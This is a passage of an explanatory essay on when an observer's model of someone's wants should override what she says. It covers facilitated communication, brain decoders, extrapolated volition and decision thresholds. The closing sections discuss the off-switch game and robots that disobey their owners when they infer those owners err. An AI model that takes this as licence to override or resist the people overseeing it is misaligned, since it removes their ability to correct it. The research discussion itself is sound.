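If the supporters were right, the messages were self-reports from people nobody had been able to ask before. If the facilitators were choosing the letters, each message was an observer's model of what someone else thought and wanted, written in the first person. The difference mattered because some messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. A 1994 review found about 60 such cases. In one, a 14-year-old girl in New York State had to leave her home after her facilitator produced more than 200 rape allegations against her father, who spent time in jail. Nobody ever corroborated the allegations. According to Scientific American, courts needed scientists to establish whether the children or the facilitators had written the accusations.

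Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, ran one of the best-known tests of the method at an autism programme in Schenectady, New York. They chose the 12 people who typed most competently with help, and the nine staff members who facilitated them, and asked the 12 to type the names of familiar objects in pictures. In some trials the facilitator could not see the picture. In others the person typed without physical help. In the rest, a screen kept the person and the facilitator from seeing each other's pictures, which were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

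Without help, the participants could not do the task. When the participant and the facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct names typed were for the facilitator's picture. If the participant saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, the typed answer might be "cup" but was never "key".

*Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of facilitated communication, quotes the researchers as having had "every expectation" of finding some evidence that the messages were genuine. The facilitators also believed in the method. They told the participants that the study would prove the words were their own, and asked whether they would take part. All 12 typed that they would, with the facilitators' help. The researchers also asked parents, guardians or a committee for permission, which was wise because the facilitators now appear to have written the participants'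 consent themselves.

Other researchers found the same thing. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people with autism before and after 20 hours of training. Some facilitators reported new abilities during the training sessions, but none of the participants showed any when the facilitators could not see or hear the questions. Lilienfeld and colleagues count 19 well-controlled studies before 1999, which tested 183 cases and confirmed the method in none. They explain the typing by the ideomotor effect, in which people's expectations guide their movements without their noticing, as when people push the pointer on a Ouija board but believe it is moving by itself. The facilitators' sincerity was therefore not evidence that the participants controlled the typing.

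### What defenders of the method replied

Biklen and others objected that the tests were confrontational and made people too anxious to type. Critics answered that the same people had apparently typed well in front of television cameras, in school examinations and while officials questioned them about abuse. Defenders also suggested that autistic people might have trouble finding an exact word on demand, and that some failures did not prove the method always failed.

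Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, designed a study to meet these objections. They tested all 11 children who used the method in two schools in a Finnish city. The school's speech therapist, whom the children already knew, ran the sessions in familiar rooms and stopped if anyone seemed uncomfortable. She asked the facilitators to close their eyes while she showed a child something, instead of using screens. The researchers accepted misspellings and approximate descriptions as correct.

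The typed answer was correct in 81 of 100 trials when the facilitator knew the answer, and correct or partly correct in three of 190 when the facilitator did not. In one task, the children saw a sleeping rabbit while the facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". The answers included "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", but none mentioned a rabbit.

The answers the children gave without help are even harder to explain away, because they show that some of the children knew the words and could find them. One girl typed nonsense when a facilitator helped her describe the pictures, though she could write the correct words by herself. A boy who could write his own name with a pen produced "gåujy" when his facilitator guided him with closed eyes. The therapist also secretly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the others went on tapping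 the blank surface under the facilitators' guidance.

Some defenders point to people who later learned to type alone. That would show they can write now, but their facilitators could still have written the earlier messages. Others cite the amount of supporting research. A 2024 case study, *Augmentative and alternative communication in autism spectrum disorder*, quotes Heyworth and colleagues' claim that over 100 peer-reviewed articles support the method. But Saloviita and colleagues found that since 1999 every study that controlled what the facilitator knew had gone against the method, while every study that relied on uncontrolled observation had supported it. The supporting studies do not outweigh the few controlled ones, however many there are, because they share the same weakness. The case study also describes a boy whose father held his letter board. It reports that careful observation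 confirmed the father was only holding it, but careful observation had also convinced the facilitators in Schenectady.

Heyworth and colleagues, in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, argue for presuming that autistic people are competent to communicate. This is a good reason to keep looking for ways to ask them, and the blind tests do not show that the participants had nothing to say. But a competent person may still not be the author of a particular message. Four of the 11 Finnish children sometimes seemed to resist the facilitators by force, or by spitting and kicking. Nobody can be sure what they meant, but they did it themselves, and anyone who relied on the typed messages could easily have ignored it.

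### A patient who could answer with his eyes

Unlike the facilitators, Abdalmalak, Milej and colleagues (2017), in *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, had a second way to ask the person the same question. Their patient was a 75-year-old man in intensive care who was almost completely paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. He had recently regained eye movements of a few millimetres. Like Chaudhary and colleagues, the researchers used near-infrared light to record activity in brain areas that plan movement. They told him to imagine playing tennis to answer "yes" and to relax to answer "no".

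They asked whether a surname was his, whether he was in pain and whether he felt safe, repeating each question five times. The brain signals indicated "yes", "no" and "yes". Immediately afterwards someone held his eyelids open and asked him again, and he gave the same three answers by moving his eyes up and down for "yes" and from side to side for "no".

This is much better evidence than the withdrawn study of paralysed patants had for its claims about their happiness, because the eye movements did not depend on the decoder. But there were only three questions, and coin tosses would match the man's eyes on all three one time in eight. The researchers knew the answer in advance only for the surname question, and that answer was "yes". They did not try a false name because they had little time and put questions that mattered for his care first. A "no" also looked the same as a failure to respond,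 so a patient who had fallen asleep would have seemed to be free of pain. Abdalmalak and colleagues suggest giving "no" its own mental task, such as imagining finding one's way around a place.

The study tested whether a machine could relay the patient's answers, and he never disagreed with the machine. A decoder meant to overrule people has to pass this kind of test first, and then a harder one in which the person disagrees with it.

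### Stages of a test

The clinic could test its craving decoder in stages, starting with those that would expose a bad one most cheaply.

| Stage | What the clinic does | What would count against the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Scans the smoker when her craving is obvious and when it is obviously absent, without telling the analyst which scan is which | The scores do not differ |
| New people and settings | Has another hospital use the decoder, unchanged, on its own patients and scanner | Accuracy falls close to chance |
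| Shuffled data | Pairs scans with ratings at random and repeats the whole analysis | The analysis still finds a craving pattern |
| Independent reanalysis | Gives the raw data and code to people with no stake in the result | They cannot reproduce it |
| Other mental states | Scans people who are frightened, disgusted or concentrating hard, but not craving anything | The score rises anyway |
| Registered predictions | Records with a third party what the score and the report each imply that she will do | Her report predicts better |
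| Later endorsement | Asks her some time afterwards whether she had a craving, before she learns her score | She stands by her denial |

The analyst has to work blind in the first stage for the same reason that Wheeler and colleagues used a screen. If he knows that the smoker has gone all night without a cigarette, he may unintentionally choose settings that give her a high score.

Researchers most easily neglect the test on other mental states, because a decoder that responds to alertness rather than craving could pass every earlier stage.

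Neuroscientists who built a decoder for trust showed how to look for this. They scanned 40 people playing a game in which each could keep some money or invest it with a partner who might not share the proceeds. The decoder distinguished trusting decisions from distrustful ones in 36 of the 40 players, and in 14 of 17 people playing a similar game in another country. The researchers then applied it to 13 other sets of scans from more than 1,400 people doing other things.

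The trust score was higher when people pumped up balloons that could not burst than when they pumped up balloons that might, and higher when they looked at neutral pictures than at unpleasant ones. It did not reliably distinguish winning money from losing it, or thinking about other minds from not doing so. The researchers concluded that trust has more to do with feeling safe than with expecting a reward.

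The same results suggest that if the decoder were used on an individual, a high score might only mean that she felt safe. The balloon result is also ambiguous, because the balloons that could not burst earned no money, so the two conditions differed in reward as well as risk. Showing that a decoder does *not* respond to something also requires many participants. In one of the reward tasks, the trust decoder was right for 67 per cent of only 18 people, which is not statistically significant. In the larger groups who looked at unpleasant pictures, 70 per cent was enough to count as a link. The evidence against a link with reward comes mainly from the other tasks, one of which had 490 participants.

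The decoder also always compared two scans of the same person. If a craving decoder passed such tests, the clinic could use it to tell which of two moments involved more craving, but would need further evidence to conclude from either score that she had a craving at all.

A registered prediction is useful only if the report and the score imply different behavior. For example, the smoker says she would refuse a cigarette this afternoon, but the decoder's score implies that she would accept one.

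### When the treatment produces the approval

The person's own later judgment is an appealing criterion. If the smoker looks back and says, "I did want one, I just hadn't noticed", nobody is imposing a verdict on her. Later judgment is also one of the few criteria that could apply to her considered aims, which can't be determined from a purchase or a craving.

But the clinic may have caused her later opinion. If the technician tells the smoker her score and then asks whether it was right, he may cause the agreement he is trying to measure, much as false feedback changed people's preferences in the choice blindness research. He should ask for her opinion before she learns the score.

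Acting on the score makes this worse. Suppose a model scores someone as wanting wireheading, she sincerely refuses it, and doctors go ahead anyway. Afterwards she asks them never to stop. Her approval shows that the stimulation works as designed, but she would probably have given it even if the model had been wrong about her beforehand. Less extreme treatments raise the same doubt, since a drug that lifts a person's mood may also make her more likely to approve of having been given it.

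Such approval can be weak evidence that the model was right. Suppose there is an even chance that the model was right, and that after the treatment 90 per cent of people approve if it was right about them and 80 per cent approve if it was wrong. A person's approval then raises the chance that the model was right only from 50 to 53 per cent, while her disapproval lowers it to 33 per cent. When a treatment tends to make people approve of it, their disapproval is stronger evidence than their approval.

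Researchers can estimate the 80 per cent figure only if they also ask some people for whom the model was probably wrong, or who received the treatment for another reason. Without that comparison, a high proportion of patients could be satisfied even if the model's predictions were unrelated to what they had wanted. The clinic could also ask the smoker beforehand which later opinions she would accept as her own. She might say she would trust her opinion after a month without cigarettes, but not while taking a drug that makes her agreeable. Her answer could be mistaken, but the treatment would not have influenced it.

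### Counting only the disagreements

A decoder can pass all these stages with high overall accuracy and still be the wrong one to believe when it contradicts the person. Overall accuracy includes cases where the two agree, and those cases can't show which is the better guide.

Suppose the smoker and people like her answer yes or no when asked whether they want something, a decoder also produces an answer, and the clinic has a good independent way to check which answers are right. In 90 of 100 cases both are right, in one both are wrong, and in nine they disagree. The table shows how accurate the people and the decoder would each be overall.

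| Disagreements in which the decoder is right | Decoder's overall accuracy | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.7% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 70% | 96.3% | 92.7% |

A company could truthfully advertise the first decoder as right more than 92 per cent of the time, but when the decoder disagreed with the person, it would be wrong in 70 per cent of cases.

The clinic should therefore count disagreements and see how often the decoder wins them. If it were no better than the people, it would win about half. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a decoder that really wins 70 per cent, with no more than a 5 per cent risk of being fooled by one that wins half, the clinic needs about

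n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))² ≈ 37 disagreements.

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance. With 37 disagreements, the decoder would have to win at least 24 to pass. If only nine cases in 100 produce a disagreement, the clinic has to collect about 410 cases to find 37. A smaller advantage is much harder to detect. If the decoder wins 60 per cent of disagreements, the clinic needs about 153 of them, or 1,700 cases.

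Most research on craving falls far short of these numbers. The study that used the craving signature to predict relapse had 39 patients. If nine in 100 had disagreed with the signature, that would have been three or four people.

The clinic also needs evidence other than the reports and the scans to determine whether the person's report or the model was right in each of the 37 cases. It can check a disposition by watching what people do, but there may be no independent way to check a felt urge, in which case a larger sample will not help.

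No single smoker would sit through 410 scans, so the disagreements would have to come from many smokers. Their results could show that the decoder is usually right when it contradicts similar smokers, but not that it works on any particular smoker.

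## Extrapolating to what someone would want

A clinic can find out whether the smoker will accept a cigarette by offering her one, but it can't test this way whether she would want to quit if she fully understood what smoking was doing to her. She doesn't have that understanding yet and may never have it, so neither her saying that she is happy as she is nor her continuing to smoke refutes the claim that she would want to quit.

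Some claims about what a person would want if they knew more are easy to accept. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so a friend can safely say that he would ask for box B if he knew where it was. The friend adds one fact to a want Fred already has, and can check the claim by opening both boxes and asking him again. In harder cases, learning more would change what the person cares about, and someone would have to explain why the new want should count as hers.

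### Railton's informed adviser

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagined a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances, pictures it all vividly and makes no mistakes in reasoning. This adviser would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what the adviser would want him to want.

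Railton asked what the adviser would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because the two can differ. An adviser who knew every street in the city would not need a map, but he would want Lonnie to carry one.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could know enough. To advise someone on how to live, the adviser would have to know what each possible life is like, and for some lives a description is not enough. If he lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect his experience of the later ones. Sobel's example was an Amish man who has no idea what else society could offer him. Someone who had already lived in a modern city could not find out what it is like to live that way. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end, each life would have left him with different standards, and he would have to choose which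 standards to use when comparing the lives.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid woman can read about mountaineering without grasping what it is like for someone who enjoys danger. If her adviser were a version of herself who could grasp this and everything else, that adviser would no longer be timid, and the actual woman could reasonably ask why she should care what this stranger wants for her. Sobel also worried about how the adviser would see the person being advised. A healthy person who imagines living with severe brain damage may think she would rather be dead, and an adviser with vastly greater powers might think the same of an ordinary life.

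Railton distinguishes wanting something from wanting it for someone else, which partly resolves this. An adviser who has come to love climbing need not recommend it to a timid woman. But the distinction doesn't guarantee that the adviser will care about her, or judge her life by standards she would recognise.

A defender could also require less than full information. Lonnie needs to know only that he is dehydrated, and someone choosing between two flats doesn't need to know what it is like to be Amish. This works in many everyday cases, but the defender must then decide which information is relevant. In 1996 Rosati proposed instead that the imagined improvements should count only if the person herself, thinking normally and calmly, would accept that they give her improved self authority over her. The timid woman might accept advice from a version of herself who had talked to climbers, but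 reject it from one who had lost her fear.

In 2005 David Enoch asked why improved conditions should matter. We trust what someone sees in good light because the light helps her see what is already there. But if a person's wants are what make something good for her, there may be nothing already there for better information to reveal. Sobel replied that information lets a person respond to the thing itself instead of a false picture of it. This reply explains Fred's diamond and Lonnie's milk well, but it helps less with the timid woman, because turning her into someone who enjoys danger changes more than her picture of climbing.

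### Yudkowsky's proposal for everyone

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, asked what a superintelligent AI should aim at if someone managed to build one safely. He thought its programmers had no right to impose their own morality on everyone else and would probably get it wrong. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, and act on that.

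The AI would start from a detailed model of each person's mind and predict what that person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further together with other people. The prediction includes the last condition because people form their values partly by talking and living with one another, so a model of someone thinking alone would leave out part of her development.

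In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate no one. If Fred's hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred would want, although Fred has decided to do it.

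He uses three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much the person contradicts herself, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. She would readily accept a short-distance result once someone explained it. She would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance result, and a long-distance one would make no sense to her.

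People would still disagree after all these changes, though Yudkowsky expected them to disagree less, because some disputes rest on factual mistakes and others on impulses that the people involved would rather not have. He also thought that love adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't, since two enemies each want the other to lose, while someone who wishes everybody well opposes neither. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse were more doubtful that careful reflection would lead people to the same moral views.

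The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wants agreed strongly enough. It would weigh how strong and clear a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not make everyone eat them. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that such rules about influence mostly belonged to a later stage, when they could be based on people's extrapolated wants. If the predictions were too chaotic, or people turned out not to want anything in common, the AI was supposed to stop rather than guess.

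He admitted that the result could be terrible for a minority. If 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to ignore the other 20 per cent. He still refused to include a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three in ten of them wrong.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that a "last judge", chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, might look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. The judge could only approve or veto the outcome, because anyone who could edit it would be ruling the world. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a judge was necessary, and he saw that one might easily refuse a good outcome. Even an American opponent of slavery in 1800 might have been so appalled by marriages between black and white people in 2000 that he vetoed the whole future.

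Repeated vetoes can also let the programmers steer the outcome. If they try several versions of the procedure until the judge accepts one, they are choosing among the results. Choosing one of *n* results gives them log₂ *n* bits of influence, which is about 1.6 bits for three attempts and 4 bits for 16. Yudkowsky thought about three attempts would be acceptable, but 16 would suggest the programmers didn't know what they were doing.

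Even if all this worked, it would not show what the smoker herself would want. Yudkowsky says the AI would look for something acceptable across a wide range of possible future wants, which might not match any individual's best decision. He also says he would not feel obliged to change his mind if the result disagreed with him. An observer trying to correct the smoker about her own wants would need the model of her mind, but not the procedure for combining it with everyone else's.

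### Christiano's simulated person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define the goal precisely enough to write it down as mathematics. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is good instead of telling it the answer. Christiano thought his result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he says he does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

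The definition starts with a long recording of one person, which could include her brain activity as well as what she sees, hears and types. A commenter on the LessWrong post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* explains how such a recording could define a simulated person. Many computer programs would reproduce the recording. The definition gives each of them a weight that depends on its length in bits, ℓ(p):

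weight of p ∝ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs dominate. The hope is that the shortest program that reproduces a long enough recording would work much as her mind does, because storing everything she did would take far more bits. The commenter acknowledges the difficulty of separating the person from the rest of the world. A short program might reproduce the room and the scanner along with her.

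The definition then gives the program different inputs. The simulated woman has centuries to think about what is good, somewhere safe and quiet. She eventually produces a utility function U, which scores how good each possible future is, and the AI tries to maximize that score. U is well defined even if nobody runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. The AI would have to estimate U by reasoning about what the woman would probably conclude.

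Christiano's definition avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a person's wants from her mistakes. It requires only a prediction of what she would do, so the two can stay mixed together. But the simulated person keeps her mistakes and has to find them herself.

A participant in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* liked the design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics than some alternatives. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the assumptions are still there, hidden in technical choices such as whether the simulated woman should get hungry. Hunger makes people less generous and worse at thinking, but knowing hunger helps them sympathise with people who suffer. The designers would also have to decide whose brain to use and how long to run the simulation. Each choice might change U, and few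 people have any intuition about whether 200 years of thinking would be better than 500.

*extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano leaves the hard part to imaginary people. It suggests studying how humans make decisions, working out the essentials of that process, and then improving the process by its own standards. This would be more useful to an observer today, since neuroscientists can at least start on the first step. But someone would still have to decide which of a person's standards to improve her by. Fred's standards might include both his belief about hatred and his loyalty to his friends, and improving him by one could lead to a different result than improving him by the other.

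### Where introspection comes back in

Both proposals are meant to rely less on what people now say they want, but they still rely on people's judgements about themselves, though at different points.

| Stage | Coherent extrapolated volition | Indirect normativity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | The model of Fred includes what he believes about hatred and who he hopes to become | The recording can include what the woman says about herself, but nobody has to label any part of it as a want |
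| Simulated reasoning | The extrapolated Fred considers which of his desires he wants to count | The simulated woman spends centuries asking herself what she values |
| Final check | A last judge may look at the outcome and accept or reject it | The definition has no separate check, because U is whatever she concludes |

*Indirect decision theory* explicitly defines the utility of a world as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection, which makes utility a self-report given under imaginary conditions.

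In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, the commenter who questioned the scanner's authority also thought it odd to take preferences from brain scans instead of from what people say, and then refine them by reflective equilibrium, in which someone adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Reflective equilibrium relies on introspection, so if introspection is too unreliable to identify someone's preferences, it is unclear why we should trust it to refine them.

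The simplest version of this charge has a good answer. Someone who asks herself what caused a choice is trying to discover a fact, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show that she often gets it wrong. Someone who asks what to do from now on is, in Moran's account, making up her mind rather than reporting a cause. An accountant might check a client's bank statements because he distrusts her memory of what she spent last year, and still let her decide next year's budget. It would not be odd to correct the facts first and then let the person reflect on them.

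But reflection also uses facts about oneself. The client may decide to save for a cottage because she believes she was happiest in the country, and her bank statements can't confirm that. In the choice blindness experiments, people gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. A simulated person who did the same could spend centuries building a philosophy on an invented reason. If each step in her reasoning has a 99 per cent chance of being sound and she never corrects a mistake, the chance that every step is sound is 95 per cent after five steps, but only 37 per cent after 100. These figures are too pessimistic because people do correct themselves, but they can correct only the mistakes they notice.

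One way to deal with this is to give the person accurate facts about her own mind as well as about the world. Yudkowsky's later summary of the proposal, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes the condition that people know themselves perfectly. That answers the commenter in principle, but in practice the facts would have to come from an observer's model, and the extrapolated person would firmly believe any errors it made about her. If a faulty decoder led the smoker to believe that cigarettes didn't tempt her, she might reason flawlessly and still conclude that she could safely keep a packet in the house.

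### When the order of learning matters

Even if the facts are correct and the reasoning is sound, the order in which the person learns things could still affect what she ends up wanting.

The order in which a person learns things shouldn't matter if learning changes only her beliefs about facts, because someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability reaches the same conclusion from two pieces of evidence whichever comes first. But living through something can also change the standards by which she judges what comes next.

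Take a nurse who has to choose between a job in a small island clinic and one in a city hospital. She cares equally about getting to know her patients and doing demanding work. The island scores 8 out of 10 for getting to know patients and 3 for demanding work, and the hospital scores the reverse. Her weight for knowing patients is *w*, so

value of a job = *w* × (score for knowing patients) + (1 − *w*) × (score for demanding work).

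At first *w* is 0.5 and each job is worth 5.5. To inform her fully, we let her spend a year in each. The first job she tries shifts her weights by 0.2 towards what that job does best. The second shifts them back by only 0.1, because she now judges it by what she learned to value in the first.

| | Island first | Hospital first |
|---|---|---|
| *w* after the first year | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| *w* after the second year | 0.6 | 0.4 |
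| Value of the island job | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Value of the hospital job | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| The job she wants | Island | Hospital |

If she starts on the island, she comes to think that nursing means knowing people over many years, and she finds the hospital impersonal. If she starts at the hospital, she comes to think that nursing means saving people whom few others could save, and she finds the island slow. In both cases she has done both jobs and reasoned well.

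Averaging the two results gives 5.5 for each job, which is where she began. Letting her choose the order now wouldn't help, because she has no reason to prefer one over the other. Nor would asking the later versions of her, since each would probably say that her own order had taught her what mattered. If she forgot the first year before starting the second and then remembered both, she would have two sets of standards and no third set for choosing between them.

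In Yudkowsky's terms, her extrapolated want has a large spread, and he would leave both options open until she had decided for herself. That is sensible, but a procedure might not detect the spread. He suggests that if one order of applying the changes produces no agreement among people, the AI could try one other order. A similar rule for the nurse would stop after the first order, because it gives a clear answer, and would never try the second, which gives the opposite answer.

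Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this is a general problem. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may well give different answers about what she would want, and her current wants need not single out one of them. An observer who says what the nurse would want if she knew more should therefore say what she would learn and in what order. The claim "If you tried the island first, you would want to stay" may be true even though there is no answer to what she would want if fully informed.

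### Which extrapolations anyone can check

Yudkowsky's definition of a short-distance result suggests testing such a result by explaining it to the person and seeing whether she agrees. If the clinic's model predicts that the smoker would want nicotine patches once she knew how they worked, the clinic can record that prediction, then explain the patches to her and ask whether she wants them.

A smoker might agree with the model's prediction because the explanation was persuasive, rather than because the prediction matched what she wanted. The clinic could check this by giving some smokers an equally persuasive explanation of a prediction the model made for somebody else. If nearly as many people accept those predictions, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right about what they want. The useful cases are those where the model predicts a change of mind, because predicting that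 nobody will change may also be right most of the time.

Researchers have measured how wants change when people learn more. In 2009 Angelo Volandes and colleagues described advanced dementia to 200 older people and asked what care they would want if they developed it. About half also watched a two-minute video of a patient. Of those who heard only the description, 64 per cent chose care aimed only at comfort, compared with 86 per cent of those who also saw the video. Six weeks later, 29 per cent of the description-only group had changed their minds, compared with 6 per cent of the video group.

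The video seems to have given people more stable views, which is some reason to count it as better information. But a film of a different patient might have moved them differently, so "what she would want if she knew more" depends on both what she learns and how she learns it. Researchers could test for the nurse's problem in the same way, by giving two groups the same material in opposite orders and comparing what they want at the end. If the groups differed, a model would have to specify the order to be right about what people would want after learning it all.

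Medium-distance predictions are harder to test. Someone could predict what students will want after years of education and then wait to find out, but the education might create those wants rather than reveal them, just as a treatment can cause a patient to approve of it. People are also poor judges of how much they will change. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, participants of all ages said they had changed a lot over the past ten years but expected to change much less over the next ten. Some may have exaggerated their past changes. Still, a person's confidence that she will never come to want something is weak evidence against a prediction that she will want it in ten years.

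Nobody can now check what a person would want after centuries of simulated thought, or what humanity would want if everyone had grown up further together. Success with short predictions would not show that a model gets these longer ones right, because it could be right about the patches every time and still go wrong once the smoker's standards began to change. A last judge could say whether the outcome looked acceptable, but not whether it was what people would have wanted. Yudkowsky defines long-distance results as ones that make no sense to the people they are supposed to describe, so those people could not recognise a correct one.

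## Whether to override, defer or ask

Suppose the smoker has asked her doctor for treatment to help her quit, but an app that logs her purchases predicts that she doesn't want to quit. The doctor could cancel the treatment, go ahead as she asked, or tell her about the prediction and ask her again. His choice should depend on how likely the prediction is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do.

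### The threshold for an override

Let p be the chance that the model is right when it disagrees with her. Let G be what she gains from an override if the model is right, and L what she loses if it is wrong, both compared with doing as she asked. If the app is right, cancelling the treatment spares her some unwanted appointments, which we can score as 2. If it is wrong, she loses help that she wanted and might go on smoking for years, which we can score as 10. An override has the better average result only if

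p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

Here the threshold is 10/12, or 83 per cent. In the earlier example, a decoder with a 5 per cent chance of being broken was right in 53 per cent of disagreements. If the doctor cancelled treatments on evidence of that quality, the average result would be 0.53 × 2 − 0.47 × 10, a loss of about 3.6. He should go ahead with the treatment even though the decoder is slightly more likely to be right than the patient.

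The threshold can also be very low. Bernheim and Rangel's American visitor to Britain steps into the road after looking the wrong way. A bystander who grabs her arm may save her life, and if he has misjudged the situation, he delays her by a second or two. With G = 1,000 and L = 1, he should act even if the chance that he is right is only about one in a thousand.

The formula is harder to use when people disagree about G and L. These numbers measure how much each outcome matters to her, so the doctor has to estimate them, and the same belief can distort all his estimates. If he thinks she doesn't want to quit, he will probably also underestimate how much she would mind losing the treatment. Before either of them sees the app's prediction, he can reduce this risk by asking her how bad each mistake would be.

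### Telling her and asking again

The doctor can often do better by telling her what the app found and then following her second answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people agree with the app's finding when it is right, and 5 per cent agree when it is wrong because the doctor sounds convincing. The table gives the average result of each choice, with G = 2 and L = 10 as before.

| Chance that the app is right | Do as she first asked | Override | Tell her and follow her second answer |
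|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −7.6 | −0.2 |
| 53% | 0 | −3.6 | +0.4 |
| 90% | 0 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 97% | 0 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

If the conversation is almost no trouble, asking again is the best choice whenever the app's chance of being right is between about 29 and 92 per cent.

This depends on few people giving in when they were right. If the app is right in 53 per cent of such disagreements, asking again would do more harm than good if 14 per cent of the people who were right gave in, instead of 5 per cent. The choice blindness experiments suggest that this could easily happen, especially if the doctor asks the patient why she wants to go on smoking, because that question assumes the app's prediction is correct. He should tell her that the app is wrong in nearly half of such disagreements and ask what she thinks of its prediction.

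Telling her may also change what she wants. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* describes research at Stanford University in which people were told they had a genetic tendency towards obesity or a low capacity for exercise. The news changed how their bodies responded to a meal or to exercise, and those told they had the high-risk gene did worse than those told they had the protective one. The researchers had assigned the results at random, so the genes could not explain the difference.

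Similarly, a smoker who hears that she doesn't really want to quit might lose heart and turn down the treatment. The doctor should wait a few days and ask whether she has changed her mind again. If she hasn't, he should follow her new answer when deciding about the treatment, but he shouldn't count it as a success for the app, since hearing the app's finding may have caused her answer.

### When a machine should wait for an answer

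Computer scientists have studied this choice for machines that infer what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot designed to do what is best for its owner without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for its owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

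If the owner always knows what is good for her, waiting for her answer is never worse on average than the alternatives. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking's value to the owner is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance she will say yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than booking at once because she refuses whenever the booking would be bad for her.

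People also make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered an owner who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the owner's probability of approving the action rises as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and her answers are a good guide to what benefits her, and less when its estimate strongly favours one choice and she is likely to overrule it.

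Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The argument rests on the toddler's limited ability to reason, so they add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Designers can't make every machine very uncertain so that it always defers, because a machine that doubts its estimates more than the evidence warrants is less useful to its owner.

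In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and acts on that. They proved that if the person makes mistakes and the second robot's model of her is correct, the second robot does better on average. It does better only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

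The second robot can do worse than the obedient one if its model omits something the person cares about. For example, if a robot choosing homes had data on size and price but not traffic, it would treat a buyer's refusal of a house on a main road as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, which is the safer error, and still did better than the obedient robot.

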